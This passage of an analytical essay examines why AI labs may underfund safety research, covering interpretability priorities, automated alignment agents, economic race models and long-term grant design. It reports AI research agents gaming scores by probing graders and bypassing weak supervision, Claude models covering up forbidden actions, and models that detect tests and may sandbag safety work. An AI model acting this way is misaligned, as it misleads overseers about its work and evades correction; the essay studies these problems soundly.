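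Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the test had shown, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task because a classifier that relies on only a few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against autoencoders, and that the team had changed its view because of several results. Smith and colleagues had acknowledged that "harmful intent" might not be a simple concept inside the model.

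Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. DeepMind's experience partly supports this. By looking at the autoencoders' features, the team noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a flaw that would have skewed the probes, though Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws by simpler means. Discoveries are also hard to count, and if managers judged a research programme by benchmark scores, they would give it little credit for them.

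DeepMind's decision looks more like a sound reading of the evidence than a bias against uncertainty. The team ran a test whose result was uncertain, then planned to explore other uncertain topics, such as how models trained to deceive work internally. The earlier enthusiasm for autoencoders is a better example of predictable returns attracting researchers. They had a score they could keep improving, and Smith and colleagues advised them to spend much less time improving it and more time finding out why autoencoders failed at useful tasks.

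Expecting a method to be useful today is still risky because, as Levinthal and March warned, even good ideas tend to work poorly at first. Smith and colleagues recognised this. They wrote that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and that they might return to autoencoders if someone made real progress.

### Shorter horizons at both labs

A month after DeepMind published its results, Dario Amodei argued for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He thought it unacceptable for people to depend on very powerful AI systems without knowing how they work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into the field. His argument is compatible with DeepMind's findings, which concerned one family of methods. But he was asking labs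 to spend more on research whose results nobody could forecast, partly because he thought time was short.

Both labs' teams have since moved towards work with quicker results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), DeepMind's team described a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to explain models' mechanisms fully, but now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

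If labs favour legible returns, they should prefer research that produces results within 18 months. But most of Lindsey's reasons concern what safety teams now need. Claude models had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output becomes less informative and tools that read their activations become more valuable.

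Fast progress in AI could also justify a short horizon. Suppose a project has a 30 percent chance each year of becoming useless, because a new kind of model replaces the one it studies or the danger arrives first. A one-year project then has a 70 percent chance of finishing in time, and a five-year project has a 17 percent chance. Even a perfectly patient lab would choose the short project unless the long one was worth more than four times as much.

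Anthropic still does exploratory work. Its new priorities include basic research on how models think and how training generalises. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a recent technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers.

Each lab could choose sensibly and the labs together could still do too little long-term research. Each might count on someone else to continue the search for a full explanation, like the players who took the ruby and hoped that others would explore. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is continuing that search. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that people can describe individual neurons in language models concisely and predict when those neurons will respond.

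Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition because the tangled neurons in one well-known image model came mostly from fixable design problems. After ordinary design improvements, with no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider theory a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in it. If the theory is right, researchers may be able to study networks without sparse autoencoders, and the labs may have turned away from full explanations too early.

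A striking result can also interest a lab in uncertain research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### AI models as safety researchers

If AI models can do safety research, a lab can get more of it by using more compute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI models work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had also studied. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves.

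Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and S is the strong model's accuracy after training on only the weak model's answers. If W is 60 percent, C is 80 percent and S is 65 percent, the training has recovered 0.25 of the gap between W and C.

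Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their best result was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which shared their findings on a forum, reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The methods worked less well in other settings. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another that was tested worked only on mathematics. When the researchers applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which could have been chance. The agents had worked with small models, of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they were using.

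They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted their results and used the new score to tell whether the change was correct. On the coding problems, some ran the programs to see which ones worked, ignoring the weak model they were supposed to learn from.

When the agents chose their own starting points, they soon converged on a few approaches. Assigning each agent a different direction kept the search broad and led to faster progress and a higher final score.

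In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. A training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the model's improvement on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. With two benchmarks, closing 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one and 20 percent on the other would earn 40 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 50 percent.

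The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems, including on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

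The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledged. The human researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high through luck alone. That is too little to explain the 65-point difference on deception, but the agents' chance to learn from failed attempts might explain much of it.

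The models may have lost some general ability as they improved. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced it, but their check could miss a fall of 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier experiment. A monitoring system found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly cases where agents reran the same training hoping for a better score by chance, and none of the reported methods involved it.

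In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72 percent.

### What a lab would get for its compute

Anthropic has argued that safety research generally needs less compute than training a frontier model, but automation could change that. Anthropic may be spending roughly $360 million a quarter on safety compute, which would pay for about 7,500 agents working around the clock at $22 an hour each. Neither experiment produced a scaling law for automated research, so a lab cannot yet forecast what ten times as many agents would achieve. Wen and colleagues think the main limit will be finding measures that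 agents can improve without learning to game them.

A lab could also get less safety research than it expects from its agents if they put less effort into safety than into capability research. Suppose a model completed 10 percent of a set of safety tasks and 16 percent of equally difficult capability tasks. The lab would need 60 percent more compute to complete as much safety work as capability work. A research director unaware of this might conclude that safety research was less productive and cut its budget. The lab could detect the shortfall on tasks with graded answers, but on open-ended questions nobody would know how much more the model could have achieved if it had tried harder.

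Checking a model's effort may also become harder. The AI publication Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors and mentions much more often that it may be in a test. A model that recognises a test could work harder during it than afterwards.

### Measurable problems and vague ones

Automation should make some safety research easier to fund. A director can see what the agents cost and how much they reduced deception on a benchmark, then decide whether to buy more. But this mainly helps with problems that already have benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose their ten problems partly because benchmarks existed, and contrasted them with harder ones, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, where no objective benchmark can show whether a solution works. So the bias against uncertain work would persist within safety research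 even if the total safety budget grew.

Wen and colleagues hope instead that if agents take over the well-defined problems, human researchers will have more time for "vaguer, riskier bets". This would require a lab to keep paying people to make those bets after agents have begun producing measurable results much more cheaply. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives some reason to doubt that labs will do so, since in it stronger rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that is harder to measure.

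A lab could give the vague problems to agents too, but it would have trouble checking their work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents could convince researchers that a dangerous model is safe even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing a danger. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in ten million. If there were a 5 percent chance that all ten had the same blind spot for the danger, the chance that they all missed it would be at least 5 percent.

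*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three trials at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read the records often got the wrong impression. When the researchers used a score as a proxy for an alignment question, the AI agents often misunderstood the point of the task.

Even measurable problems may become slower to study. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and researchers might need many such runs to observe one reliably. Chen and colleagues worried that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

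## Competition, harm to outsiders and safety work that pays

A lab could spend too little on safety even if its managers knew exactly what alignment research would achieve. Rivals might force it to hurry, or most of the harm from a disaster might fall on people outside the company. In several economic models of AI races published in 2026, labs take too much risk for these reasons even though they know what safety work would achieve.

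### Why more rivals can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build AGI, an AI system as capable as people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed.

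With more rivals, a firm can gain more from speed relative to its chance of winning. Suppose that chance equals the firm's share of all the firms' combined speed. A firm with no rivals gains nothing by hurrying, because it will win anyway. With one equal rival, going 1 percent faster raises its chance from 50 percent to 50.25 percent, a relative gain of about 0.5 percent. With four equal rivals, it raises its chance from 20 percent to 20.16 percent, a relative gain of about 0.8 percent.

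When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused, so it might as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical level it makes AGI more dangerous.

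In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that danger arises once there are two competitors and that additional competitors make everyone less reckless. The models therefore all predict that a second lab adds danger, but they differ on the effect of a fifth. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports experimental evidence that people in a two-player race made less safe choices when they fell behind.

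### When two firms will slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only after the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. In the simplest version, the disaster then arrives at a constant rate, h.

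A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. What the firms do depends on where h lies relative to two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

A firm that races gains capability faster, by 1 − g, than one that keeps pace with safety. When both firms race, each one's progress takes away part of the other's gain, and the first cutoff is the amount their profits still grow. If h is below this cutoff, racing is profitable and both firms race. The second cutoff is the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows down alone. If h is above this cutoff, the leader does better to slow down even if its rival never will. Between the cutoffs, both firms would do better to slow down together, but each will race if it expects the other to.

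If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with these values, the danger grows over time but is equivalent to an h of 0.9. Two evenly matched firms that kept pace with safety would each earn 0.40 per unit of current profit, compared with 0.345 from racing. But a leader that slowed down temporarily against a rival determined to race would earn only 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced too.

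Faster safety research makes restraint easier. With a constant danger of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, and endless racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But neither firm in the model can pay to raise g, so the model explains why labs hurry better than how much they spend on safety. Secrecy can make restraint harder, because a firm that hides its new AI models until release can build a lead before its rival responds.

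In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that when firms cannot restart once they stop, two rivals always take the technology at least as far as a single firm would. A lab without rivals would still accept some danger for profit.

Remarks by two lab leaders in January 2026 fit these models. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks are weak evidence, since chief executives lose nothing by blaming competitors. When Anthropic published figures on its research and compute in September, it said it would expect them to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. Those figures also covered how much research AI does and how well people oversee it, so the comment was not specifically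 about safety's share of compute.

### Impatience, shared danger and the contest for first place

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits the pressure to race into three parts. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each use 5 percent of their compute for safety, choose how much to use for capability research, and leave the rest for customers.

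A catastrophe at any one lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a valuable business, and one also wins a commercial prize. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over that rival by about 2.5.

In most cases, slowing down gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, which reduces the danger. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe. A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces this total by at least

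Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much finishing early improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half. With three labs, the hurdle is then about 8.3 percent a month.

Impatience accounts for 0.25 of the hurdle's 8.3 percentage points. Another 0.5 points come from danger to the other labs, because a lab that slows down makes all three safer but counts only its own third of the benefit. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for the prize. If the three labs followed a common rule that maximised their combined profits, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent, because one of them will win the prize however slowly they all go.

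In the race, labs put half their compute into capability research, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the common rule, capability research gets 0.06 percent of compute, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent. Gan attributes more or less of this difference to the contest depending on which pressure the calculation removes first, because each makes the other stronger.

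| Share of the difference in risk due to the contest | If racing has a 75% risk | If racing has a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Danger to other labs removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

These figures illustrate the theory and do not measure any real lab. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, then chose the value of κ that produced this result. The share attributed to the contest is therefore whatever the other two pressures cannot explain. Gan also assumed that labs discount the future at only 3 percent a year. At 15 percent, as in a company with a high hurdle rate, impatience would account for 1.25 points, danger to other labs for 2.5 and the contest for about 4.5. Impatience, which is one way that predictable work could displace slower work, might therefore matter much more than it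 does in the original figures.

The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk were below about 12 percent, labs would not devote half their compute to capability research at any value of κ. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed race.

The effect of safety research is perfectly predictable in this model. A year of it at the usual share of compute cuts all later danger by 64 percent. The labs race anyway, so uncertainty about safety research isn't needed to explain their reckless speed. But the model cannot explain small safety budgets, because Gan fixed the share of compute that goes to safety. If the labs could choose that share, they would move compute from serving customers to safety, because serving customers earns them nothing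 in the model.

Gan also tested what would happen if every lab had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, taking compute away from customers, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would help less if only one lab held back than if all followed a common rule. If one lab slowed to the coordinated pace, its two rivals would cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent.

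All this depends on how much a lab gains by being first. Critics writing in Lawfare argue that a lead in AI is worth less than people assume, because rivals quickly copy new methods and AI products have few of the network effects that keep customers with the first company. In Gan's model, halving κ would reduce capability research from 50 to 8 percent of compute. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can delay the release of AI systems when firms wait to learn from their rivals' experience.

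### Harm that falls on outsiders

Even the common rule in Gan's model maximises only the labs' own profits, which exclude losses to everyone else. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models also ignore those losses. A lab without rivals would do the same unless the law or its own principles prevented it.

Courts can make a company pay for harm, but it cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion could cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. Safety research that made the disaster 1 percentage point less likely would be worth $50 billion to society but at most $5 billion to the lab's shareholders. If the research cost $10 billion, the lab would turn it down even if the result were certain. This is the capture problem from the earlier worked example.

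*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt strangers. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, customers may leave, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent it as well as a legal one. The company has much less commercial reason to prevent a catastrophe whose victims never bought the product. Trout also expects labs to neglect safety research because it has large upfront costs and its findings help competitors.

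### Uncertain research that labs do fund

Labs pay for a lot of capability research without knowing what it will produce, which is a serious problem for the predictability argument. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, had dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, who worked with him on the 2020 scaling laws and co-founded Anthropic, said the same day that better training methods let models become more capable with the same compute or less, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, 2026).

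Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including reinforcement learning. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more. Kaplan still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas.

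Labs bet early on reinforcement learning, investing heavily before anyone had published a reliable forecast of its returns, though they may have had private forecasts. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best models' scores on its capability index rose almost twice as fast as before, at about the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues didn't publish their scaling curve for reinforcement learning until 2025.

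Capture explains this more easily than predictability does. A lab that finds a better training method can keep it secret and sell a better model. Anthropic, for example, gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic and other labs have published plenty of alignment and interpretability research, which suggests they expect to lose less by sharing it.

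In Gan's model, labs that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, partly because none of them could gain a lead. Capability research is so valuable to a lab because the lab can keep the results to itself.

A defender of the predictability argument can reply that although researchers don't know beforehand whether a capability idea will work, they can usually test it quickly and with little compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and training data from different years between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, which would take about seven hours on one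 modern AI chip.

The combined result of many uncertain ideas may also be fairly predictable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a formula in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under one rough formula, doubling the compute for experiments while keeping the same number of researchers would speed up progress by about 37 percent. A research director can still use the formula to defend a budget without knowing which ideas will work, but safety researchers have no comparable formula.

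Quick tests do not suit every idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that labs measure algorithmic progress every few months, and notes that many improvements work much better at large scale. In his made-up example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that judged the design by the small run might drop it. If labs often make this mistake, the preference for quick results also harms capability research they could have sold, which capture alone would not explain. Sutskever said such harm occurred between 2020 and 2025.

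The reply is partly convincing, but it shifts the argument from forecasts to feedback. Labs evidently tolerate uncertainty before they spend money, so the lack of a forecast cannot by itself explain small safety budgets. Slow or ambiguous feedback still could. Most capability research gives quick feedback and also lets the lab keep much of the benefit, so we can't tell from its funding which matters more.

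### When safety helps to sell a model

Some people at AI labs doubt that scaling and safety compete. Alignment research can make a model more useful, since customers want an assistant that follows instructions and does not invent facts. Labs may fund this kind of safety work generously, although they might record it as product development.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains why labs in a race may still cut safety work that helps them make faster progress. They have reason to cut it if spending the money on something else would help more.

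Safety measures can also make a product worse or more expensive to develop. Chen and colleagues' methods weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, and OpenAI's monitoring added to development costs. A lab might accept both drawbacks to prevent a scandal, but not to prevent a harm that customers would never notice.

Another argument is that safety researchers need the most advanced models. Wen and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since a method that worked on small models barely improved a production version of Claude. But a lab could let researchers study its current best model for longer before training a better one. DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a fairly small model, and Goodfire is not a frontier lab.

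Revenue from capable models also pays for safety research, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests that richer labs can be safer when there are few of them. But the same money increases the pressure to train the next model, because investors expect a return. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and expects that labs will have to outpace their competitors to profit from that spending.

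### Telling the explanations apart

Every frontier lab has rivals, so researchers cannot directly observe how a lab without them would behave. They could instead compare the share of a lab's budget that went to safety in years when it led the field and years when it was behind. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of thin safety budgets.

| Main cause | A lab without rivals | Safety work that sells | Uncertain work that sells |
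|---|---|---|---|
| Managers favour predictable returns and quick feedback | Still neglects slow safety research | Gets funding if results are quick and measurable | Loses funding if results are slow or hard to measure |
| Competition rewards speed | Slows down and can spend more on safety | Gets funding if it does not delay the next model | Gets funding if it could give the lab a lead |
| Most of the benefit of safety goes to outsiders | Still neglects safety research that protects outsiders | Gets funding | Gets funding |

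## Long grants that tolerate failure: the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

If slow or ambiguous feedback is holding safety research back, a lab could promise its researchers longer support and judge them later. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical research, has long supported its scientists in roughly this way. Guided by a theory of how employers should pay people to explore, economists have compared the work of HHMI scientists with that of similar scientists on ordinary government grants.

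### A contract that forgives early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models an employer who can see whether each of two periods ends in success or failure, but not how the employee works. In each period the employee can use a known method, try a new one or slack off. In Manso's illustration, the known method succeeds half the time, and an employee who slacks off still succeeds a quarter of the time. The new method has only a 30 percent chance of success at first. If it works once, its chance of working again is 70 percent, and if it fails, the employee does better to return to the known method. Suppose that either method takes effort worth 1 per period.

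An employer can prevent slacking by paying 4 for each success. Working by the known method raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which adds 1 to expected pay, just enough to compensate for the effort. But this contract discourages employees from trying the new method. An employee who tries it first and then acts on the result can expect 0.86 successes, and so earns less on average than one who uses the known method twice and can expect one success.

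With these values, Manso's formulas give the cheapest contract that makes the employee willing to try the new method.

| Result of the two periods | Standard contract pays | Exploration contract pays |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Failure, then success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.7 |
| Success, then failure | 4 | 0 |

The employer pays nothing for an early success alone, because the known method is more likely to produce one. Instead, the employer waits for the next result, because an employee who succeeded with the new method has a 70 percent chance of succeeding again, compared with 50 percent for one who used the known method. The employer pays a little for an early failure, because employees who try the new method fail more often than those who use the known one. Employees who slack off fail even more often, so the contract needs a large reward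 for two successes to keep the employee working.

Holmström had argued for tolerating failure because luck makes strong rewards risky for the employee. The employee in Manso's model does not mind risk, and the exploration contract has a larger top reward than the standard one. Its incentives depend on the order of the successes and failures.

The employer also has to commit in advance. If it could promise pay for only one period at a time, no contract in this example would lead the employee to try the new method. Paying for an early success would favour the known method, and paying for an early failure would favour slacking. The employee also needs prompt feedback to know when to give up on the new method. Threatening to dismiss people who fail discourages slacking but makes the known method more attractive. Manso found that an employer may therefore do best to keep an employee it would rather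 dismiss.

Over two periods, this employer would pay more for exploration and get fewer successes. Exploration is worthwhile only if the discovery lasts or spreads. If the employee stayed with the new method after an early success, exploring would produce more successes on average from the fifth period onwards. In a team of four, it would do so within two periods if one person explored and the others could copy a success. If a lab found a good method for detecting deceptive models, many of its teams might use it for years.

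However, the model assumes that the employer would gain from a discovery. A lab that kept little of the benefit of a safety discovery would have no reason to offer this contract.

### Howard Hughes scientists and government grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research. A standard NIH grant, the R01, funds a particular project for about three to five years, with goals the scientist sets out beforehand. When the grant runs out, a panel of other scientists helps decide whether to renew it, and if the NIH declines, the money stops.

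HHMI funded scientists instead of projects and let them change direction as they liked. At the time of the study, appointments lasted five years. The first review was fairly lenient, and HHMI gave scientists it did not renew another two years of reduced funding.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 who relied on NIH funding and had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They used prize winners because a comparison with all NIH grantees would mostly have shown that HHMI picks good scientists. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then looked at how each group's work changed after the appointments.

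After their appointment, HHMI's scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more that ranked among the most cited 1 percent. They also published about 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less, after adjusting for age, than any of the same scientist's earlier work. Their papers' keywords were newer and changed more from those of their previous papers, which suggests that they were moving into new topics. Azoulay told MIT News that scientists need "time to experiment and potentially fail".

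The change in topics and the near doubling of hits are better evidence of exploration than the increase in flops. If HHMI had simply chosen better scientists, they should have had more hits and fewer flops, whereas scientists who take more risks should have more of both. HHMI's scientists did have more of both, but the number of flops grew slightly more slowly than the total number of papers, so a typical paper was no more likely to flop than before.

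Later research suggests that NIH renewals do discourage risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 periods of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth.

| What made a grant risky | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Its papers disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | −11.1 points |
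| Its papers tended to be either hits or flops | −9.5 points |
| The scientist had moved away from previous work | −6.9 points |
| Few others in the field were studying the same thing | −4.0 points |

The penalty was larger for inexperienced scientists and in newer areas of research. The study covers only projects the NIH had already funded once, so it probably understates how much the whole process discourages risk. Among the grants the NIH renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, which suggests that reviewers were too strict. Some penalty may still be sensible, since many risky projects are bad.

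Reviewers renewed grants for novel research more often. A lab's managers could have the same preference. They might welcome a new safety topic that promised results within months but turn down an old one whose results were uncertain.

### The lemonade stand

HHMI's scientists differed from other scientists in funding, freedom and prestige all at once. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) isolated the effect of pay with a laboratory experiment. Each participant ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, and the recipe and colour of the lemonade. In a letter, the previous manager described a strategy that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but only for participants who also changed the recipe and lowered the price.

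The main experiment randomly assigned people to five pay schemes. One paid a fixed wage of 50 cents a round, and another paid half the profits from all 20 rounds. The exploration scheme paid half the profits from the last ten rounds and nothing for the first ten. Two variations on the exploration scheme ended the game after ten rounds for anyone whose profits were too low. One paid them nothing and the other paid them $2.50.

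| Pay scheme | Early rounds spent outside the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration, with dismissal and compensation | 59% | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Exploration, with dismissal only | 47% | 45% |
| Share of all profits | 51% | 40% |

(The last column leaves out people whose game ended early.)

People who received a share of all profits mostly made small adjustments to the previous manager's strategy, especially if they disliked risk. Those on a fixed wage could experiment freely but put less effort into it. They spent about 24 seconds per decision, compared with 30 or 31 for the groups in the table's top and bottom rows, and fewer of them kept careful records. Of the three groups that faced no threat of dismissal, the exploration group made the highest average profits and cost the least in pay.

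The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit of the exploration scheme. Compensation for dismissal restored some of it, which supports HHMI's practice of continuing to fund scientists for a while after turning them down for renewal.

Exploration looked good partly because of how the experiment was designed. A better location existed, ten rounds were enough to find it, and profits made it clear when someone had. Safety researchers may spend years on a problem without any comparable measure of success. A lab could still forgive their failures, but it could not reward later success if it had no way to recognise it. The fixed-wage group's results suggest that researchers might then explore more than if the lab paid them for quick results, but that some would not try very hard.

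### Exceptional people, larger budgets and secure jobs

HHMI may have picked scientists whose promise did not yet show in their records, and comparing past publications cannot rule this out. HHMI also gave its scientists more money, which could explain some of their extra papers even if they did not change how they chose their research.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of money, time and selection. They asked professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving a grant of random size and length and to say how it would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more willing to take risks. Larger grants made people more likely to expand their current projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to try something unrelated. So money alone probably does not explain why HHMI's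 scientists changed topics.

But all the effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30 percent longer or larger changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. HHMI has since extended its appointments from five years to seven, saying that this would let scientists take more risk. If the survey is right, the extra two years will not change much. On average, the professors would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it a year longer. Scientists also had mixed feelings about a grant the NIH introduced in 2015 that offered more time and less money.

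Answers about an imaginary grant may not predict what people would do with a real one. The survey also varied only size and length, whereas HHMI also changed how it judged scientists. Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. A long and forgiving programme might still help a lab by attracting people who want to work on slow problems.

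Findings differ on who responds to secure funding. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of European Research Council grants in which early-career winners were more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, while senior winners were not. This is nearly the opposite of what Myers and Tham found. Perhaps a real European grant gives young scientists the security that American professors get from tenure. The same paper describes a Japanese comparison in which competitive grants led to more novel research than steady internal funding among high-status scientists, but less among low-status ones. Junior safety researchers might therefore need protection more than well-known ones do.

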